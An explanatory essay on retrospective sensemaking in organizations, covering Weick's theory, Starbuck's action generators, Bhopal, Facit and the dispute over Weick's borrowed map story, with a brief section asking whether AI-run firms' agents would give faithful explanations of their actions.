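# Retrospective sensemaking: how organizations construct reasons after they have acted

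## What is the difference between having a reason and giving one afterwards?

In retrospective sensemaking, people look back at what they have done and turn it into a plausible story that they can act on. The idea comes from organization theory, the study of how companies, government agencies, hospitals and other organizations work. Its main author was Karl Weick (1936–2026), an American psychologist who spent most of his career at the University of Michigan. In an obituary for the Academy of Management, Daniel Butcher described sensemaking as the work that made Weick's name. Weick and the theorists who followed him hold that people in organizations often act first and work out why afterwards.

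If organizations construct reasons after they act, a reason given a year later in an annual report or a witness statement may not have existed when the organization acted. Readers cannot tell from the wording whether anybody had it in mind at the time.

### The ordinary picture and the reversed one

Most people would say that an organization acts when somebody notices a problem, the people with authority over it meet, compare the options and choose one, and their staff carry out the choice. In this view, the reason exists before the action, and anyone can learn it later by asking the people who were at the meeting or reading the minutes.

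Herbert Simon, the economist and political scientist, gave this sequence its standard academic form in 1960, dividing it into "intelligence" (diagnosing the problem), "design" (working out possible solutions) and "choice". Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues (1995), in *Opening up Decision Making*, found that a large share of later field research followed Simon's lead. They also cite the management scholar Charles Schwenk's 1985 concern that researchers often tested the sequence by interviewing managers after the event. Managers may remember events as more orderly than they were, especially when the interviewer's questions already assume a series of stages. The usual picture of how people decide therefore rests partly on accounts they gave after the decision.

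Starbuck (1983), in *Organizations as Action Generators*, distinguished a problem-solving mode, in which a problem sets off a search for a solution, from an action-generating mode, in which people act and then come up with a problem that the action can solve. A factory starts producing each morning because its founders set it up to produce, investors paid for the machines, and the staff came to work expecting to run them, not because somebody has just analysed a problem. Advertising, budgets and annual picnics go on in much the same way. In Starbuck's view, managers still have to justify all this because modern societies regard action without a specific reason as irrational, so they supply a problem, a threat, a success or an opportunity as the reason.

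One of Starbuck's cases is Facit, a Swedish maker of mechanical calculators that employed 14,000 people by 1970. When electronic calculators appeared, Facit's top managers classified them as a "competitive threat", a familiar kind of problem that they knew how to meet with slow, planned change. This let them keep making mechanical calculators. Demand then collapsed, and the board sold the company after two years of losses. Starbuck thought that the action-generating mode "seems" to account for a large percentage of what organizations do and the problem-solving mode for a very small one. He gave no figures, so this is better read as an experienced observer's judgement than as a measurement.

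### Prior reason, operative cause, later account

The question is difficult partly because "reason" has several meanings, which philosophers had to separate for individuals before anyone could do so for organizations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes the considerations that favour an action, the considerations that move the person who acts, and the facts that explain why the action happened. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity moves him, and the fact that he believes in it explains the killing. Nothing favours the killing, since she is innocent and even infidelity would hardly justify murder.

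The same entry imagines a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax would reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to have it, but the minister is corrupt and introduces it because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. If she then gave a speech about child obesity, everything she said about the tax could be correct and still leave out her own reason. People who judge an explanation by whether it gives a good reason for the action can miss the omission.

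Three terms apply these distinctions to organizations. A *prior reason* is a consideration that someone weighed before the action. An *operative cause* is whatever produced the action, whether or not anyone weighed it. A *later account* is an explanation of the action given afterwards.

A reason someone had before acting is often what caused the action, but not always. The encyclopedia's example is a person who has two reasons to vacuum the house early in the morning: there will be no time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. That person may be aware of both reasons and act on only one. Habits, standing rules and software defaults also produce many actions that nobody thought about at the time.

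A later account, unlike a prior reason or an operative cause, is a statement, and "later" refers only to when it is made. It may report either one accurately, as a diary entry written the next morning may. It is a *rationalization* when it presents as a prior reason something that played no part in producing the action. The person offering it may sincerely believe it.

### An invented example: the depot

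In an invented example, a wholesale firm runs a depot whose lease comes up for renewal in March. The landlord wants a ten-year term, but the property department has no authority to sign for more than five, so the lease lapses and the firm stays on from month to month. In May the personnel department freezes hiring at the depot because it makes no permanent appointments at sites without a lease. By August the depot is short of staff and behind with deliveries, so the logistics department reroutes its orders to another warehouse. In October the last employees leave and the firm hands back the keys. Nobody in the three departments ever proposed closing the depot, and no meeting discussed it. A year later costs have fallen, and when a board member asks what happened, the chief executive replies that the firm closed the depot to cut costs.

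Of the three, the board has heard only a later account, which the chief executive put together a year after the event. There was no prior reason for the closure, because nobody weighed one. There were prior reasons for each step (a limit on lease terms, a hiring policy, late deliveries), but they were reasons for doing something else. The operative cause was those same three steps, each helping to bring on the next. The saving is real, but it played no part in any of them, so the explanation is a rationalization.

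Suppose instead that a finance analyst had written a memo in January recommending closure to save money, and that nobody in the three departments read it. The verdict changes, because cost is now a prior reason that someone weighed, but it still had no effect, since the depot would have closed without the memo. This case is the most likely to mislead an investigator, who would find a document with the right date and argument and might well stop looking.

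Or suppose there was no memo, but hiring stopped because the firm's personnel software blocks vacancies at any site whose cost per order passes a threshold. Whoever set the threshold presumably had costs in mind, but nobody weighed this depot's costs. Cost still helped to close the depot, so the chief executive would be partly right, by luck. Finally, suppose the chief executive had quietly arranged all three steps to save money. The board would hear the same explanation as in the other versions, but here it would be accurate, because saving money was a reason the chief executive had beforehand and it caused the closure.

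Cases like the depot occur in real organizations. In *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980), Carol Weiss drew on interviews with 155 senior officials in American federal, state and local mental health agencies. Her team had planned to ask them what kinds of decisions they made, but the question caused so much discomfort in trial interviews that the researchers asked about "the main functions of your job" instead. Weiss concluded that policy often builds up through small steps in many offices whose staff have little idea of the direction they are taking together.

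She gives the example of a state agency that is short of office space and moves to a suburb with poor public transport. The move reduces the number of employees from the inner city while the agency's equal opportunity office is trying to recruit more minority staff. Her evidence is weakened by the officials' interest in placing responsibility elsewhere. Federal staff pointed to Congress, state staff described themselves as a conduit for money, and local staff blamed the rules from above. Someone may have made a decision even when many people in the chain disclaim it.

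### Where Weick comes in

What the chief executive did for the board is an example of sensemaking. *Organizing and the Process of Sensemaking* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 2005) defines it as "the ongoing retrospective development of plausible images that rationalize what people are doing". Weick still cited this as the usual definition in *Sensemaking, Organizing, and Surpassing* (2020).

In this definition, "retrospective" means that people make sense of things by looking back at what they have already done or said. "Ongoing" means that they do this all the time, not only when a board member asks a question. "Plausible" means that the story must satisfy the people who hear it and let them get on with their work. It may be accurate, but it doesn't have to be. "Rationalize" is broader here than the term rationalization above. It means to make something look reasonable, which people can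 do with a true account.

Weick made the core point in 1969 when he wrote that people make past deeds "appear sensible" both to themselves and to those to whom they feel accountable. For the chief executive, the board is such an audience. Weick's theory also covers how people's actions create part of the situation they then have to interpret, and in the 2020 essay he warned against treating deliberate looking back as the whole of sensemaking. In the depot case, the theory predicts that the chief executive will have a sensible story ready, but checking whether that story is true requires the facts about March, May and August.

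### Organizations run by AI

Everything so far concerns people explaining what people did. In an *AI-run organization*, AI agents (programs that act on their own to pursue a goal) make most of the operating decisions and pass work to one another.

The start-up Andon Labs put a vending machine in the San Francisco office of the AI developer Anthropic and let an AI agent run it as a business, with no human input. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, the experiment had grown into AI-run stores and cafes within a year. A single agent running a vending machine is a business but hardly an organization. HurumoAI, a start-up that the journalist Evan Ratliff founded as an experiment, comes closer to being one because it had departments. According to Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*, Ratliff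 shared the post of chief executive with an agent called Kyle. Other agents headed technology, human resources, and sales and marketing, and the head of sales and marketing supervised a human intern.

Humans can therefore hold posts in an AI-run organization. By contrast, the consultancy BCG has sketched an "AI-only firm" with no human employees, in which a central agent oversees a network of specialized agents. BCG describes this firm as still conceptual.

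The depot could close in the same way if AI agents handled its leases, hiring and order routing, each following its own rules. A year later, the board might ask another agent why, and be told that the firm closed the depot to cut costs. Do AI systems also produce their reasons after the fact when people ask them to explain themselves? And would people investigating an organization run by AI find reasons that existed beforehand, or create new ones?

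The answers may be different for AI agents than for people. Agents that work through written messages can record their actions as they take shape much more fully than human departments do. Many language models also write out reasoning steps before they answer or act, but these help an investigator only if they are faithful, meaning that they report what actually drove the output. Researchers have to test that by experiment.

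### Who needs to know

Owners, courts and regulators ask organizations why they acted, and they use the answers differently. The depot firm's board, for example, might be pleased with the saving and approve closing two more sites on the same plan, even though there was no plan. The result was luck, because nobody had checked how closing a depot affects customers or how much it saves. The board would also fail to learn that three of its departments can together shut a site without anyone noticing.

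Suppose several of the depot's workers had complained about unsafe loading in February, and one of them sues, alleging that the firm closed the site in retaliation. In many countries the case would depend largely on why the firm closed it. Cutting costs is a lawful reason, so an employer who did retaliate has a motive to offer it. A judge who accepts any sensible later account as the original reason will excuse that employer, but treating every late explanation as a lie would mean ruling against a firm that merely blundered, whose managers made up a reason because somebody asked them for one.

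Regulators mostly want to stop a thing from happening again, so they need to know what caused it more than what anyone's motive was. If the closure left local pharmacies without supplies, a regulator who believed the chief executive would look at the firm's budget, when the fault lay in how its departments shared information. AI-run firms make the problem harder. Davis (2026), in *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees*, warns that "algorithmic corporations" could exploit labour and manipulate prices, and argues that governments already have the tools to prevent it. Some of those tools begin with a demand for an explanation. If one AI agent raised the price and another wrote the explanation after the regulator's letter arrived, the regulator would still have to find out what caused the increase.

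## How does action come before understanding in Weick's theory?

The depot's chief executive arrived at the cost-cutting explanation by looking back at steps that three departments had taken for other reasons. Weick described how people do this in *The Social Psychology of Organizing* (1969, revised 1979). As Tsoukas, Patriotta and colleagues (2020) explain in *On the way to Ithaka*, he modelled the process on natural selection, following the psychologist Donald Campbell. Organisms vary, their surroundings eliminate most of the variants, and the survivors pass on their traits. In Weick's version, people act and so produce events that could mean several things (enactment), settle on one meaning (selection), and remember it the next time they act (retention).

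### From a gauge reading to a belief

Weick (1988), in *Enacted Sensemaking in Crisis Situations*, imagined an operator in a chemical plant whose gauge shows an unexpected rise in temperature. The operator might tap the gauge, call the supervisor, walk out to look at the tank or go ahead with a tea break. Weick did not count this stimulus and response alone as enactment. But each response produces a new stimulus that would not otherwise have existed, so the operator partly creates the situation they face next. For example, the supervisor may arrive and offer an opinion, or the tank may have heated up for another quarter of an hour.

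Enactment has two steps. People first *bracket* part of what is going on, singling it out for closer attention under the guidance of their preconceptions. An operator who believes that most odd readings come from fluctuations in the electricity supply will attend to the gauge and ignore the tank. People then act on what they have bracketed and so change it, often in the direction they expected. Weick called the result an enacted environment. He said plainly that the reactors, pipes and valves are real, but people supply their significance, along with whatever their own actions have altered.

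Weick's example ends there, but it can be continued through the cycle. Suppose the operator taps the gauge and the needle drops back. The gauge may be sticking, the power may have dipped, or something may really be heating the tank while the needle moved by chance. Weick calls such a situation *equivocal*, meaning open to more than one interpretation. In selection, the operator applies an interpretation that has worked before, such as that the gauge sticks, and drops the others. That interpretation can then become a reason for the earlier action. If the supervisor later asks why nobody checked the tank, the operator will answer that it was only the gauge, and may well believe that this thought prompted the tap, even though the tap may have been only a habit.

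Retention stores the chosen interpretation as a *cause map*, a remembered set of if-then beliefs linking actions to results. Here the belief is that if the reading jumps and someone taps the gauge, the needle will settle. In Weick's account, cause maps supply expectations, which shape what people do in new situations, and labels, which shape how they classify past ones. After a few rounds, the operator has a history of incidents labeled "sticky gauge," though one or two may have had another cause.

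The same circle can do more harm in intensive care. Doctors predict that a baby born at 22 or 23 weeks is very unlikely to live, so they withdraw life support, and the baby dies. The death then looks like further evidence for the prediction. Weick took this example in 2020 from an article by Dominic Wilkinson, who wanted doctors to be honest with themselves and with families about how often they cannot know what would have happened. Wilkinson did not argue that doctors should always continue treatment.

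Weick wrote in 1988 that "action precedes cognition", but in his account people start with preconceptions, which guide their bracketing. An operator who taps a gauge already has years of beliefs about gauges, and lacks only an understanding of this episode, which comes after the tap. Such a preconception can be an operative cause of an action without being a prior reason for it, because nobody weighed it. The theory therefore allows people to have beliefs, and even reasons, before they act. It implies that their explanation for a particular act often took its final shape after the act was over.

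An organization that keeps repeating this cycle could lose touch with its surroundings. Tsoukas and colleagues point out that, in Weick's model, an organization meets the outside world directly only in enactment, and otherwise works on its own earlier interpretations. Weick thought an organization seldom closes itself off completely, because preconceptions are usually weak, actions are usually new in some respect, and people remember badly. He also recommended using the past in one stage and distrusting it in another. In the 2020 essay he cites the rules of forest firefighting crews. They post lookouts and keep in touch by radio, which uses what they know about the fire, and they mark at least two escape routes in case they are wrong.

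### The maxim as a procedure

Weick summarized the cycle with the question "How can I know what I think until I see what I say?" The English political scientist Graham Wallas had already reported the line in 1926, as a little girl's answer to an adult who told her to be sure of her meaning before she spoke. The question can be read as a procedure in which each step uses what the previous one produced.

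| Words of the maxim | What goes in | What the person does | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| "what I say" | Earlier beliefs and the present situation | Speaks or acts | Words or deeds that the person can look back at |
| "see" | Those words or deeds, and the earlier beliefs again | Picks one reading of them | An interpretation |
| "know what I think" | The interpretation | Keeps it as a view of their own | A belief to use next time |

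According to Weick, the belief affects both what the person says next and how they interpret what they have said. The chief executive's answer to the board can go through the same steps. "We closed it to cut costs" starts as a reply to an awkward question. Hearing it, and seeing the board nod, the chief executive concludes that cutting costs was the firm's policy on depots, and at the next meeting proposes closing two more to cut costs. The explanation given after the first closure is now a reason held before the next two. An investigator who found the minutes of the second meeting might wrongly assume that the first closure had also been decided on cost.

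The procedure describes a person thinking aloud at a meeting quite well, but it describes a barrister reading out a prepared speech rather badly, though the barrister may have followed the procedure while drafting the speech. Weick did not say how much talk is of each kind.

### The debt to Schutz

Alfred Schutz, an Austrian philosopher and sociologist, gave Weick the idea that meaning comes from looking back. Schutz saw experience as a continuous flow, with no separate events in it until a person stops, looks back and picks out a stretch that has already passed. Only then can the person say what that stretch meant. Weick liked to cite Søren Kierkegaard's remark that people live life forwards and understand it backwards.

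In his 1995 book, *Sensemaking in Organizations*, Weick argued that people's concerns when they look back affect what they find. They are also looking at a memory, so anything that disturbs it changes the meaning they find. Looking back a year later, when costs have fallen, the depot's chief executive sees the hiring freeze as a cost-saving measure. If customers had been leaving instead, the same freeze would probably look like a blunder. People looking back usually find too many possible meanings and need their present priorities to choose among them.

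Schutz accepted that people plan before they act. Tsoukas and colleagues note his observation that people picture a project as already completed, in the future perfect tense, as in "By June I shall have moved house." Such a plan looks back from an imagined end, and some later theorists have built a forward-looking version of sensemaking on this idea. Anyone who has such a picture has a reason before acting. Schutz's premise therefore supports the claim that people need an end point, real or imagined, to say what an action means. It does not by itself support the stronger claim that reasons come only afterwards, which needs evidence about how often people have such a picture beforehand.

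### Why some justifications harden

Weick accepted that people's reasons for acting are normally self-evident or uninteresting, and that a casual explanation is enough for an action they can undo, play down or disown. To explain the cases that need a more elaborate reason, he used an account of commitment that the organization theorist Gerald Salancik had published in 1977. Commitment here means being tied to an action, whether or not one feels enthusiastic about it. People become committed when the action is public, irrevocable and freely chosen.

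Suppose a hospital director announces at a press conference that the hospital will shut its maternity ward, and builders start converting the ward the following week. When protests begin, the director can't reverse the closure, because the builders have already taken out the delivery rooms, and can't pretend it was a minor matter, because every local newspaper reported it. Nor can the director blame the health ministry, which had left the choice to the hospital. The director therefore has to show that closing the ward was right. If any of these three circumstances had been different, the director could have avoided justifying the decision, for example by saying that the ministry had ordered it.

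Weick held that explanations people develop under these conditions are often stronger than beliefs they form when less is at stake. They lead people to pay attention selectively, act confidently and bring about what they believe. The director will look for evidence that small maternity wards are unsafe and fund the larger ward across town until it really is safer.

How firmly people defend a reason is therefore poor evidence of when they arrived at it. A director who had studied the safety figures for a year and one who first read them the day after the press conference would both defend the closure firmly. If Weick and Salancik are right, a confident, detailed answer in an interview may show only that the person could not back out of the decision, though interviewers sometimes take it as a sign that the person had thought the matter through in advance.

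Nobody had committed to closing the depot, so at first a weak explanation would have been enough. But the chief executive then told the board that the accidental closure had been a deliberate decision, and from then on had to defend it.

Weick saw some benefit in tenacious justifications. In a confusing situation, they give people enough structure to orient themselves, and a more accurate view can follow. But an explanation that someone keeps defending tends to become an assumption, and people do not look for the cause of a problem among their assumptions.

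### Bhopal

Weick's main case is the Bhopal disaster. In December 1984, methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly poisonous chemical, escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Weick worked from published accounts, including Paul Shrivastava's 1987 book on the disaster and *New York Times* reports from January 1985.

In Weick's reconstruction, the trouble began during pipe cleaning. Someone failed to insert a slip blind, a plate that seals off a section of pipe, and water backed up into an MIC tank, where it started a chemical reaction. The plant stored MIC in 60-ton tanks rather than 55-gallon drums, so a small omission could have a very large effect. Managers had disconnected the refrigeration equipment meant to keep the MIC cool. The tank heated up, its safety valves ruptured, and the gas escaped.

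Weick attributed the failure of people at the plant to see the danger to two earlier commitments. One was to secrecy about the production of MIC, which management justified as protecting a competitive advantage and preventing "unnecessary" alarm. As a result, he argued, secrecy was one of the last things workers considered as a contributor to the crisis. Staff did not sound the warning siren until gas was already leaking into the air, switched it off after five minutes, and did not restart it until gas had been escaping for 90 minutes. People living nearby needed the kind of alarm that management had used secrecy to avoid.

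The other commitment was to the plant's safety. Management had publicly announced that it had corrected all the violations listed in a September 1982 safety report. After that announcement, managers took safety for granted, and it deteriorated in several places. Because they assumed the plant was safe, they could justify disconnecting the refrigeration as a relatively safe way to save electricity, reduce costs and recover the freon coolant for use elsewhere in the plant. The savings were real, but the justification relied on the false premise that the MIC would be safe without cooling, and the earlier announcement had made that premise hard to question.

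Weick also describes a self-fulfilling prophecy that started with top management. Managers were thinking about business strategy, not safety, when they judged the Bhopal plant unimportant and gave it little money for maintenance. Workers who concluded that their unit did not matter became careless, skilled people left, and the plant became as poor as management had supposed.

Weick's analysis is persuasive, but it supports less than it seems to. He infers the blind spots from what people failed to do, and his own article lists other things that would have slowed them down. Operating crews had shrunk from 12 people to 6 per shift. The instruments were so crude that workers relied on their eyes watering to detect a leak. The superintendent on duty came from the administrative side of the factory and, according to workers, arrived in a panic asking what to do. A plant with no commitment to secrecy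 might have reacted just as badly. Weick also calls the choice of secrecy public, which is odd because it can hardly have been public outside the company.

Weick says that managers at Bhopal justified switching off the refrigeration by its savings, but not whether they thought of the savings before or afterwards. A former project engineer told the *New York Times* that top management had decided saving money was more important than safety. If that is right, saving money was the managers' actual reason, and they had it before they acted. But the engineer was speaking after the disaster, so this too is a later account. Bhopal is better evidence that a justification steers people's attention once they hold it than that the justification arose after the act.

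Weick wrote that crises have many causes, but that it was worth exaggerating the human contribution, even to the point of "hyperbole", because this might reveal places where people could intervene. That is sensible for preventing accidents, but it means readers should not take the article as an estimate of how much commitment contributed to this accident.

More than twenty years later, Weick returned to the case in *Reflections on Enacted Sensemaking in the Bhopal Disaster* (2010) and concluded that the usual close link between thinking and acting had broken down at the plant. People doubted too little, rarely updated their hunches and accepted "a low standard of plausibility". According to *Sensemaking revisited*, a later article on the theory, Weick found that the staff first understood the leak as something happening in "a factory that's stopped", although this did not match what the workers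 were experiencing. This was a reasonable first assumption, since people do not expect a disaster at a plant that is not running.

### Seven properties, and plausibility in particular

In the 1995 book Weick listed seven properties of sensemaking, which scholars still use as a summary of the theory:

- It is grounded in identity. People work out what happened partly by working out who they are, and a chief executive who takes pride in running a lean firm will find economies in the past.
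- It is retrospective, for the reasons that Schutz gave.
- It is enactive of sensible environments, as when the operator taps the gauge.
- It is social. Other people, including an audience that is only imagined, affect which stories a person considers.
- It is ongoing. People are always in the middle of something, and they notice that they are making sense of it mainly when something interrupts them.
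- It works from extracted cues. A single detail, such as a needle dropping back, stands for the whole situation.
- It is driven by plausibility rather than accuracy.

The last of these has caused most of the argument. Weick's case for it is largely practical. People under pressure often cannot wait for an accurate account, and while they are acting they cannot tell which of their perceptions will prove accurate, partly because the action is changing the situation. Acting on a coherent story will at least give them new information. He also had philosophical grounds, which Tsoukas and colleagues trace to the American pragmatists, especially William James, who held that a true belief is one that proves good to hold for definite reasons. Weick wrote in 1979 that once somebody has imposed a construction on a stream of experience, "it's nonsense to say that the construction is wrong or right".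 One can say only that other constructions are possible and perhaps more interesting.

This is defensible for some constructions. Whether a bad year was "a setback" or "a period of learning" may have no right answer. But "We closed the depot to cut costs" is a causal claim, and the dates of the lease and the hiring freeze are evidence against it. The belief that MIC would be safe without refrigeration was also a causal claim. Weick treated that belief as a mistake, and his writing about accidents would make little sense otherwise. In practice he seems to have held that people settle for plausible stories, and that some of these stories are false and dangerous.

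On that reading, plausibility is a fair description of how people behave but risky advice. In Butcher's obituary, the organization theorist Sally Maitlis interprets Weick in a way that makes the advice safer. She says people in ambiguous situations need plausible accounts to keep acting, but those accounts have to stay open to revision. The first account, she adds, can be so comforting that leaders stop noticing information that ought to change it.

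### The map of the wrong mountains

Weick told a war story to argue for plausibility. A young lieutenant with a small Hungarian detachment in the Alps sends some men out to scout. Snow falls for two days, the men don't return, and he believes he has sent them to their deaths. On the third day they walk into camp and tell him they had given up until one of them found a map in his pocket. The map calmed them, so they waited out the storm and then used the map to get back. The lieutenant looks at it and finds that it shows the Pyrenees.

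Weick's point was that the wrong map helped because it got the soldiers moving, and as they moved they met real landmarks and could correct their course. In terms of the cycle, a false belief set off enactment, which supplied better material for selection. Gelman (2012), in *"Any old map will do" meets "God is in every leaf of every tree"*, recounts that in the mid-1980s Weick told the story to Bob Engel, a Wall Street executive about to lead a strategic planning group, with the moral that "any old map will do" when you are lost. Engel thought it would be a better story if the officer in charge had known the map was wrong and led the men back anyway. Weick passed on Engel's version in 1995 as a description of what most leaders face.

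In 2006 Thomas Basbøll and Henrik Graham traced the story, in *Substitutes for strategy research*, to "Brief Thoughts on Maps", a poem by the Czech immunologist Miroslav Holub that appeared in English in the *Times Literary Supplement* in 1977. In the poem, Holub credits the story to Albert Szent-Györgyi, a Hungarian scientist who had served in the First World War. Weick first published the story in 1982, in an article with Robert Swieringa that did not mention Holub.

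In *When do stories work*, Gelman and Basbøll (2014) compare Holub's poem with the version Weick published in 1987. Apart from the line breaks, the two are nearly identical. Weick has "icy wilderness" where Holub has "icy wasteland", his lieutenant is "fearing" that he has sent his men to die, and he adds that the lieutenant was astonished. More substantively, Weick changed Holub's "story from the war" to "an incident that happened during military maneuvers", which sounds like a documented event, and moved it to Switzerland, a neutral country where Hungarian soldiers had no reason to be.

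Weick replied in the same issue of the journal. Basbøll (2006), in *Karl Weick and I*, quotes him as saying that by the time he saw a use for the story he had lost the article with the poem in it and was not sure where he had read it, so he "reconstructed the story" as best he could. He said he would do nothing differently except add a footnote saying "source unknown". He also said that he had taken no credit for inventing the story and had used it as one example among many. A longer extract appears in the comments under Foss (2010), *Pomo Periscope XX*, a blog post about the dispute. In it Weick says that a colleague later told him the source and that he credited Holub in new work from then on.

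The reconstruction is hard to believe because, as the economist Peter Klein observed in the same comments, Weick would have had to reproduce a 136-word poem almost exactly from memory. Basbøll thinks it much more likely that Weick had copied the poem into his notes and forgotten to mark it as a quotation. That would be careless, though not necessarily deceptive. But it doesn't explain why the 1990 and 1995 versions mention Holub and still print his words without quotation marks, which is plagiarism by the ordinary academic standard.

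The story had appeared in print even before the poem. Gelman's chronology, which relies on Basbøll's research, begins with the medical researcher Oscar Hechter, who told it in the proceedings of a conference on cell membranes, published in 1972. Hechter got the story from Szent-Györgyi and compared the map to a tentative scientific model, which can stimulate good work even if it proves wrong. In his version, the map mainly gives the men the confidence to wait and then find their own way. The moral later became broader, and in a 1998 talk Weick reportedly said that if any old map will get you out of the Alps, "any old story" will help with life's puzzles. The plot has changed too. In Seal and Mattimoe's *A Pragmatic Constructivist Perspective on Sensemaking in Management Control*, the soldiers find their way with advice from villagers, who are not in the poem. Basbøll and Graham investigated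 whether the event happened and found no evidence that it did.

So the story is not evidence that plausible beliefs work. Even if it were true, it would be weak evidence, because only soldiers who survived could tell it. Gelman and Basbøll illustrate this by inventing two other endings. In one, searchers find the soldiers dead at the bottom of a ravine with the map of the Pyrenees on them, and in the other nobody ever sees them again. In a comment under Gelman's post, Basbøll adds that Weick gives no way to tell when a false map will do and when it will lead you off a cliff. Weick had himself analysed a case of the second kind, the Bhopal disaster.

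The copying does much less damage to the rest of the theory. Enactment, selection and retention don't depend on the soldiers' story, and neither does the argument about public, irrevocable and freely chosen acts. Weick said he used the story only as an illustration. Gelman anticipates this defence and asks what evidence then supports the principles. The question is fair, because much of Weick's best-known evidence consists of accidents he knew from other people's accounts.

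Basbøll has raised a more serious doubt about Weick's reading of one of those accidents, the 1949 forest fire at Mann Gulch, Montana, which killed 13 young firefighters. Weick used Norman Maclean's account of the fire to argue that the crew's organization fell apart when they could no longer make sense of what was happening. Armstrong and Lightfoot (2010), in *'The Leading Journal in the Field'*, summarize Basbøll's objection that Weick read a failure of leadership into Maclean's account because of his own assumptions, and so blamed the crew's foreman for the deaths. If Basbøll is right, Weick found in the record what his own cause map led him to expect.

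## Is there always a decision behind what an organization does?

In the invented depot case, nobody decided to close the depot, although an investigator who asks why a firm closed one usually assumes that somebody did. Weick's theory allows for such cases but gives little idea of how common they are, because Weick accepted that people bring beliefs, and sometimes reasons, to what they do. Some organization theorists go further and argue that organizations do most things without deciding to, and that observers often attach the label "decision" afterwards.

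Langley and colleagues take a decision to mean a commitment to action, which is different from a prior reason. People can commit themselves without weighing much, and some of those involved may have had reasons beforehand for a course of action that nobody decided on.

### Actions that start by the clock

Starbuck thought that organizations mostly act first and then look for a problem that the action can solve. He attributed much of this to *action generators*, routines that start at a set time or as part of somebody's job and need no outside news to trigger them. For example, a sales department that has to write a monthly report will write one even for a month in which nothing happened.

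Starbuck was building on James March and Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1958 that a simple stimulus often sets off an elaborate routine with no apparent search or choice in between. They thought such routines account for a very large part of everyone's behaviour, and for almost all the behaviour of people in routine jobs. Starbuck thought later studies of managers and journalists had shown the same for non-routine jobs.

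One objection is that somebody must have decided once. The founders of a factory chose to make something, and the workers who start the machines are carrying out that choice. Starbuck granted that some routines begin with a specific need, but argued that they become automatic once managers have assigned them to specialists, budgeted for them and given them floor space. He also thought it more likely that a routine had never met a specific need, because managers copy routines from other organizations, inherit them or learn them at business school. He cited other authors for this but gave no count of such routines.

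Reformers who noticed how long routines last have proposed ways to interrupt them. Under zero-based budgeting, each department has to justify its whole budget from scratch, not only the increase. A sunset law ends a public programme on a set date unless legislators renew it. Both require someone to decide whether an activity should continue, and to give a reason, when it would otherwise have continued without a decision.

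### How people fit a problem to an action

Managers use the word "problem" loosely. They may mean a symptom (production is low), a cause (the machines are old) or a need for action (production must go up). Starbuck kept these apart and used "problem" only for the combination of them that people put together and name, such as "the quality-control problem". He analysed every transcript of problem-solving talk he could find, and concluded that people prefer names that sound neutral or positive, and that very few of the names mention a symptom or its cause. He also cites earlier research which found that people spend little or no time describing a situation before they judge results and propose actions. When people have seen only that production is low, someone will suggest that the real problem is how to step it up, which already includes a proposed cure.

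Starbuck drew on a 1973 article by John Hewitt and Peter Hall to describe what happens next. People discuss a troubling situation in stock phrases until they agree on a cure, and only then come up with a core problem that it would solve. After that, they work out a theory of why the problem arose and why the cure will work, trying it out on past events and made-up examples and leaving out whatever does not fit. If asked later, they will probably describe the problem first and the cure last, although they settled on the cure first.

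Colleagues can support a proposal without adding a reason. Starbuck noticed that people in meetings often rephrase what someone has just said, or recite a cliché such as "He who hesitates is lost", and that listeners take this as a vote in favour. Many of these conversations are also scheduled. People at a monthly performance meeting know they should say what is wrong and what to do about it, so they do, and then fit their remarks to problems the organization already recognizes.

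Facit, the Swedish calculator maker, was Starbuck's main example. Between 1962 and 1970 its employment rose by 70 percent and its sales and profits more than doubled. In the mid-1960s it borrowed heavily to build plants so it could make better mechanical calculators at lower cost than any other company. By 1970 it had factories in twenty cities in five countries, and sales offices in fifteen.

All of its routines served that product. Facit regularly gathered information from its own customers, who liked mechanical calculators, but had no way to hear from people buying electronic ones. Some engineers and junior managers knew what was coming, but their knowledge did not reach top management. A subsidiary had even designed electronic calculators and computers, but top management declined to produce them. When demand collapsed, the managers closed the typewriter and office-furniture factories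 to save the calculator factories. The new owner's managers found that demand for typewriters was at least three times what Facit could make, and demand for office furniture at least twice. Sales staff had been turning orders away. The company recovered in less than a year.

In Starbuck's view, the label "competitive threat" served to justify what Facit's managers were already doing, and it did fit. But managers who heard only from contented customers might have chosen the label in good faith, as a forecast that turned out wrong. They also made decisions, such as turning down the subsidiary's designs and closing the typewriter factories. They closed the factories because they believed that calculators were the heart of the business, which was a bad reason but one they had before they acted. Facit is therefore a poor example of an organization that acts without deciding, and a better example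 of managers who took the assumptions behind their decisions from the company's routines.

Starbuck's one figure for how rarely organizations solve problems in the textbook way comes from the German researcher Eberhard Witte, who found in 1972 that only four of 233 decision processes closely followed the textbook sequence. According to Langley and colleagues, Witte was one of several researchers who studied purchases of data-processing equipment. A computer was a large purchase at the time and usually left a paper trail. Witte's finding is about the order of the steps. A firm that looks at machines before defining its needs still chooses a machine, and may have a good reason for its choice by the time it signs the contract.

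Nutt (1999), in *Surprising but true*, found something compatible in a study of 356 decisions in medium and large organizations in the United States and Canada. Managers often imposed a solution and limited the search for alternatives, and in two-thirds of the cases they used tactics that tended to fail. This supports Starbuck's suspicion that solutions often come before anyone has examined the problem. But a manager who imposes a solution has made a decision, and probably has a reason for it, even if only that the solution worked somewhere else.

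Neither study can show how much organizations do without deciding, because both researchers started by collecting decisions. Starbuck's material probably overstates the amount, because he drew many of his lessons from organizations in crisis, most of which did not survive, and they may have been less reflective than average.

### Looking for the moment of decision

Langley and colleagues think the difficulty starts with how researchers work. Researchers usually begin with an action, such as the purchase of a computer or the takeover of a firm, assume that someone must have decided on it, and go back to find out when. They generally find a decision, but Langley and colleagues suspect this depends a good deal on the kinds of decisions and organizations researchers pick.

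In a 1980 book, James Brian Quinn quoted a General Motors executive who often did not know when a decision had been made at the company, or who had made it, and could not remember a committee ever taking a vote. According to the executive, somebody would usually sum up a developing position, and the others would nod or state the terms on which they agreed.

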